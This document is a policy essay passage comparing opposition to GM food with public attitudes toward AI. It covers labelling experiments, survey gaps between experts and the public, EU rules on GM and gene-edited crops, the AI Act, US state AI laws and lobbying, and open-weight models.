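Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, so they may condemn a product and still buy it. Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux tested this in Grenoble for *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (2004). They had 97 shoppers bid real money for food products with different GM content, under rules that gave the shoppers no reason to bid more or less than the food was worth to them.

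About 35% of the Grenoble shoppers refused to buy the GM product at any price. Another 42% would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23% did not mind the GM content or even preferred it. Europeans in the 2005 Eurobarometer had said that a lower price was not a convincing reason to buy GM food, but it was for many of these shoppers.

The sample was small and came from one city, so the true share of refusers there could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. But the result helps to explain why supermarkets gave in when most shoppers would have tolerated GM food. A shop that might lose a third of a product's buyers has a strong reason to change the recipe, especially if the GM ingredient saves it almost nothing. In an earlier experiment, published in 2002, the same researchers found that shoppers hardly reacted to GM labels on ordinary packaging, apparently because they did not notice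 them. Bids fell once the researchers displayed the label prominently.

In July 2016 Vermont became the first American state to require labels on GM food, which allowed a test of labels outside the laboratory. A federal law overrode the requirement within weeks. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, in *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food* (2018), compared surveys of Vermonters with national surveys from before and after the requirement took effect, covering more than 7,800 people. Opposition in Vermont fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggested that labels give people a sense of control, which would fit the 1990s complaint that shoppers could not avoid GM food. But they measured attitudes, not purchases, and something else may have changed in Vermont at the same time.

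Experiments on AI labels have found a similar gap between what people say and what they do. For *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (2025), the economist Martin Abel and a colleague gave more than 650 Americans the first half of a short story written by ChatGPT. They told half the readers that AI had written it and the other half that a human had. Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up just as much of their pay, and offered just as much time on a dull transcription task, to read the ending. Yet almost 40% of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI.

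In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the argument, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

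These results suggest that a label saying "made by AI" would not, by itself, put people off AI the way GM labels might have put them off GM food. But reading the end of a story is a much smaller commitment than accepting an AI's decision about a loan or a medical diagnosis, and people might pay more attention to a label in those cases.

### People who use AI and distrust it

The first GM crops offered shoppers no noticeable benefit, which Gaskell called the "Achilles heel" of GM food. Clear benefits might not have been enough to win support. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, interviewers described apples engineered to resist disease so that growers could use less pesticide. Only about a third of Europeans supported the apples if the new gene came from another species, such as a bacterium, slightly more than the 27% who supported GM food in general. Support was 55% if the gene came from wild apples.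 The benefit was the same in both cases, so the gene's origin seems to have mattered a great deal. In The Conversation's *Revealed*, one of the researchers who analysed the survey attributes much of the difference to what people think is natural.

AI's benefits are much easier to notice than GM food's were. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them ask it for help directly. Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* reports from Pew's 2026 survey that Americans use chatbots more than ever, but only 16% expect AI to have a positive effect. If a lack of benefits doomed GM food, AI should be popular by now. It was rare for people to find GM food useful but oppose it, and none of the three common patterns in the Eurobarometer fit that description.

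People can use AI and distrust it without contradicting themselves. A student may find a chatbot helpful and still expect AI to make it harder to find a job. Nearly eight in ten Americans in the Bentley-Gallup survey thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Finding AI useful does not relieve that worry and could make it worse, since a tool that does someone's work well is also better able to replace them.

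AI's usefulness makes a boycott less likely than it was for GM food. A European who disliked GM soya lost nothing by buying a different biscuit, but someone who gives up AI may lose a useful tool or fall behind colleagues who keep using it. Users who dislike AI are therefore more likely to oppose it by voting, or by objecting to a data centre proposed near them, than by giving it up.

### When the experts are worried too

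In a 2014 Pew survey, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, a gap of 51 points. The scientists came from every field and were asked only about eating the food, so their answers did not settle the ecological and political objections. But people who wanted to reassure shoppers about their main fear, that the food was unsafe to eat, could cite a broad scientific consensus.

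AI experts are also more optimistic than the public. For *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found mainly through AI conferences. In the survey, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The gap was wider on jobs, with 73% of experts and 23% of the public expecting AI to improve how people work. The two groups largely agreed on regulation, and more than half of each worried that the government would do too little.

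However, many of the people who build AI also think it could be catastrophic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

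The researchers answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Their percentages are therefore best read as a sign of serious worry, which company leaders have also expressed publicly. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, whereas Monsanto's executives never said anything similar about GM soya.

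This makes the deficit model an even worse guide to AI than it was to GM food. A shopper in 1999 would have been reassured to learn what most scientists thought about the safety of approved GM food. Someone who learns what AI researchers think may become more hopeful about medicine and more frightened of extinction. A company that tells the public there is nothing to fear would also contradict many of its own researchers and perhaps its chief executive.

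## The regulatory and political record

Defenders of GM crops often blame European law more than European shoppers for keeping the crops out of Europe's fields. According to *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), a paper from ITIF, an American think tank that favours biotechnology, burdensome EU rules caused agricultural biotechnology in Europe to collapse. Companies could hardly get permission for field trials, university laboratories gave up the subject, and the industry moved most of its work to the Americas. If this is right, AI companies have more to fear from legislators than from the public.

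### How the EU regulated GM crops

EU law regulates GM crops by the method breeders use. Directive 2001/18 defines a GM organism as one with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Breeders had been causing random mutations with radiation and chemicals for decades, and the directive exempted those techniques because of their long safety record. Two plants with the same new trait could therefore face very different rules. Aerni (2019) objected in *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle* that random mutation is widely considered less predictable than genetic engineering.

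Two regulations extended the system in 2003. Companies now needed EU authorisation before selling GM food or animal feed, and had to label GM products and record them at every stage of the supply chain. Refined oil from GM soya needed a label even if no laboratory could find altered DNA in it, because labelling depended on the oil's source.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals and that several member states had banned products the EU had approved without a proper risk assessment to support the bans. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval, so the EU kept its system.

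In 2015 the EU legalised the national bans by letting governments forbid farmers to grow an EU-approved GM crop on broad social grounds, without pointing to a new risk. More than half of the member states used this power within a year. Aerni thinks such decisions abuse the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to restrict a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. But the change also let governments officially consider objections about farming and ownership, which Britain's vetting committee had excluded in the 1990s.

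Few European farmers grow GM crops. In the mid-2010s, the United States devoted almost 600 times as much land to them as the EU did, according to The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*. The EU's GM crops, mostly Spanish maize, covered an area smaller than Greater London. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya.

The order of events does not fit ITIF's account very well. Most supermarkets had abandoned GM food by 1999. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, when Directive 2001/18 was only just taking effect. In *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, GMWatch, a campaign group on the other side of the debate, credits consumers and the market with keeping the crops out.

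The rules probably made a recovery harder. According to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), developing a GM crop to the EU's standards often costs several tens of millions of euros, which in practice only large multinationals can afford. If so, anyone who supported strict rules out of dislike for Monsanto helped protect companies like it from smaller competitors.

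### Loosening the rules

Gene editing exposed the weakness of regulating crops by the method used to make them. Tools such as CRISPR, which researchers described in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen spot without adding a gene from another species. The result may be identical to a natural mutation, in which case no laboratory test can tell them apart. The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in July 2018 that edited plants counted as GM organisms. The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the law did not suit such plants, and in 2023 it proposed a new one.

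The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on 17 June 2026. It divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and are exempt from GM law. Breeders may delete DNA of any length, but the regulation limits the size and number of other changes. Edited plants that exceed the limits fall into category 2 and still need authorisation. Plants with genes from unrelated species, including the herbicide-tolerant and insect-resistant crops of the 1990s, stay under the old law.

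Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes this as a shift towards judging plants by their genes rather than by how breeders made them. The shift is only partial. Edited plants that tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, because farmers may spray more weedkiller on them. The regulation's preamble acknowledges that this can happen with any breeding technique, yet a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance does not need the authorisation that an edited one does.

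The new rules apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and edited plants remain under GM law until then. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders have already challenged the rules in the EU's courts. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food sector, welcomed the Slovak case and complained that most edited products will not be labelled.

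Opponents won on labelling in Britain in June 2026, when the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in removing compulsory labelling and tracing for gene-edited crops, according to GMWatch's *Review 606*. In the EU, category 2 products will still need a GM label. Category 1 seeds will also need one, but food made from the plants will not, so shoppers will be unable to avoid a product they may object to, as they were when GM soya arrived in 1996.

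### What strict rules cost

Estimates of the cost depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which wants looser rules, estimates that keeping gene-edited crops under the old law would have cost the EU between €171 billion and €335 billion a year. The yearly output of EU farms is worth roughly €530 billion, so the estimate is hard to believe unless it includes very large gains outside farming.

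The best-known estimate is for Golden Rice, a GM rice containing beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated the cost to India of going without Golden Rice. They assumed the rice had been available since about 2000 and treated the lack of approval as the government's choice.

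Wesseler and Zilberman's model recognizes that a government unsure about an irreversible decision has a reason to wait for more information. Even so, they found that a decade's delay made sense only if the government thought approval would cost at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, and estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life to the delay.

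The figure depends on whether farmers could have planted Golden Rice. The version announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and a version with much more appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists were not the main cause of the delay. The rice had done poorly in Philippine test plots, and its developers had not yet applied for approval there.

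If a usable variety would have taken five of the ten years even without opposition, and the losses were spread evenly, opposition accounts for about 700,000 of the 1.4 million lost years of life. If it would have taken all ten, opposition accounts for none. The 1.4 million figure therefore shouldn't be quoted as the known harm from opposing GM crops. However, Ingo Potrykus, one of Golden Rice's inventors, also blames regulation for much of the slow development, so the breeding problems don't rule out regulation as a partial cause of the delay.

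### Does the AI Act repeat the mistake?

Andrew Grotto, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, begins *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* by describing genetic engineering without naming it, and readers will probably think he means AI. He writes that companies, most of them American, have brought the technology to market after a generation of research, and that it could extend lives and reduce poverty. But science fiction has long warned about it, and some commentators fear that careless or malicious use could cause a planet-wide catastrophe.

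The comparison with AI fits badly on expert opinion. Grotto writes that most scientists and policy elites considered genetically modified products safe, while many AI researchers are seriously worried about what they are building. We also can't infer much about the law from the resemblance, since governments can regulate similar technologies very differently.

Brussels Signal's opinion article *EU’s vain desire to be AI regulatory boss* argues that panic over "Frankenfoods" led to bans on useful crops, and that the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, again bases law on implausible worst cases. But the duties in the AI Act have different triggers from those in the EU's rules on GM crops.

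| | What triggers the duties | What happens before sale |
|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Genetic engineering | The EU assesses and authorises each product |
| High-risk AI | The purpose, such as screening job applicants | The provider usually checks its own compliance |
| The largest general-purpose AI models | The amount of computing used in training | The developer notifies the Commission and assesses the risks |

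The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and does not regulate most others, such as AI in video games. If the EU had modelled the Act on its GM law, every product made with machine learning, including spam filters, would need authorisation.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are its closest parallel to EU GM law, because they depend partly on how a model was made. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As training becomes more efficient, models below this threshold may match older ones above it. But the amount of computing is a rough guide to what a model can do, and the European Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

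*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target use cases and impact. This approach works well for software that scores loan applications, but less well for a chatbot, which has no single purpose. As Brussels Signal points out, AI developed for harmless data analysis in one country could be used for intrusive social scoring in another.

The former French digital minister Cédric O (2023) made a stronger prediction, calling the European Parliament's draft a de facto ban on developing large language models in Europe. The final Act was softer than that draft, so nobody has tested the prediction directly. Mistral, a Paris company that O advised, has continued to build large models.

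AI rules have also been much easier to loosen so far. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review. The EU relaxed this timetable two years after passing the Act, but took 25 years to exempt any edited plants from Directive 2001/18.

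The comparison makes the AI Act look slightly better than it should, because postponing a duty that has never applied is easier than removing one that people rely on. The same amendment also added a ban on "nudification" apps, so it did not only loosen the rules. Still, Fischer (2026) describes resistance to the Act inside and outside the EU, and many countries are deliberately holding back on AI regulation. For now, the bigger risk may be that promised protections keep being delayed.

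### How the opponents of GM food won

Campaigners for slower AI development want to know how the movement against GM crops beat an industry that spent more than $140 million on US lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Trigger events, allies in government, nervous supermarkets and national bans that pushed the EU toward stricter rules all helped the movement.

AI has not yet had a trigger event comparable to mad cow disease. The arrival of ChatGPT probably came closest, but Americans' concern about AI has hardly grown since 2023, despite three years of alarming news. Data centres may gradually have the same effect as a trigger event, because people can object to a specific building. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

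Opponents of GM food had Green ministers and other sympathetic politicians in several European governments. In 2023, campaigners for a pause in AI had hardly any such allies. Few politicians support a pause even now, but AI regulation has become a serious election issue. Politics and Rights Review's *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (2026) describes public anxiety and protests over data centres reshaping American elections, while the federal government tries to override state regulation.

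The industry is spending heavily on those elections. Leading the Future, a group of political funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. But AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour it. In the GM controversy, Monsanto's rivals never paid for a campaign to regulate GM seed.

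National bans on GM products worked because EU approval covered the whole market. A few strict governments could hold up approval for everyone, and companies facing different rules in each country came to prefer one strict system. The AI Act gives national governments less room to act alone, because it sets common rules and member states generally cannot impose stricter ones.

The United States now looks more like the Europe of 1997. *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes something close to a race between American states to regulate AI more strictly, which seemed unlikely in 2023. California requires developers of the most advanced models to be transparent, New York also requires them to report incidents, and Illinois has passed the first law requiring independent safety audits. The states acted despite an executive order from President Trump that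 sought to override state AI laws.

However, no American state can stop the sale of a model in the other 49. Differing rules raised European standards because the strict governments had a veto, which a state like Illinois does not have. AI companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws can ask Congress for a single weak federal law, and the president supports them.

### Supply chains, borders and rivalry

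Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She concluded that finding out why an old policy would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson. The supermarket campaigns are a good example. Shoppers could buy GM food only in shops, and a few chains controlled most of the shelves. No group of retailers could remove all AI products, because AI companies reach people directly through websites and apps, often for free, and other firms build AI into search engines, office software and phones.

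Governments have less control over software at their borders than over crops. A cargo of soya has to pass through a port, where inspectors can test it. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of VPN software, which can hide a user's location, reportedly rose by 400%. Gene-edited plants are starting to raise a similar problem, since inspectors cannot identify an edit that looks like a natural mutation.

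Rivalry between states gives governments a further reason not to restrict AI. Governments think a country without AI would be at the mercy of one that had it, so a government that expects its rivals to continue will be reluctant to stop. GM crops caused a trade dispute, but nobody in 1999 had this fear about them. The US government has also attacked European rules directly, complaining of Europe's "regulatory suffocation" in a National Security Strategy quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*.

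The contrast with genetic engineering has weakened. Testbiotech (2026), a German institute critical of genetic engineering, warns that the United States and China now see the combination of AI and genetic engineering as decisive for military and economic supremacy, and that the EU wants to join them. The EU's new regulation on gene-edited plants does list "strategic autonomy" among the plants' possible benefits. If rivalry is beginning to loosen even the rules on plants, strict rules on AI will be even harder to keep.

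### Who controls the seeds and the models

A seed makes copies of itself, so a seed company needs the law to stop farmers from replanting what they harvest. Monsanto relied on patents and licences, a model that The New Atlantis compares to the software business. After Monsanto's American patent on its first herbicide-tolerant soya expired in 2015, universities released varieties that farmers could save and replant.

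The new EU rules allow patents on gene-edited plants. According to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), the European Parliament had initially voted to ban such patents, and a citizens' jury in Germany had asked for the same in 2024. The final law instead requires the Commission to monitor how companies use their patents and whether small firms can get licences.

AI companies depend less on patents. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few firms can make or afford. The developer can keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on its own computers and sell access to the model. It can change the price, refuse a customer or withdraw the model at any time. Governments can also make use of the limited supply of chips, and Hatz describes proposals to control it much as nuclear treaties control uranium and plutonium.

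The parallel with GM crops does not hold for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. People who have the hardware can run such a model, alter it and pass it on. A supermarket could clear GM food from its shelves in a few months, but no company or government can recall every copy of a published model. Publication therefore weakens both corporate control and safety controls, and a campaigner who wants to limit both companies and dangerous uses may have to choose between those aims.

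Users of open-weight models still depend on the companies, because almost no user can afford the computing power to train a better model from scratch. They are much like a farmer who can save seed but cannot breed the next variety.
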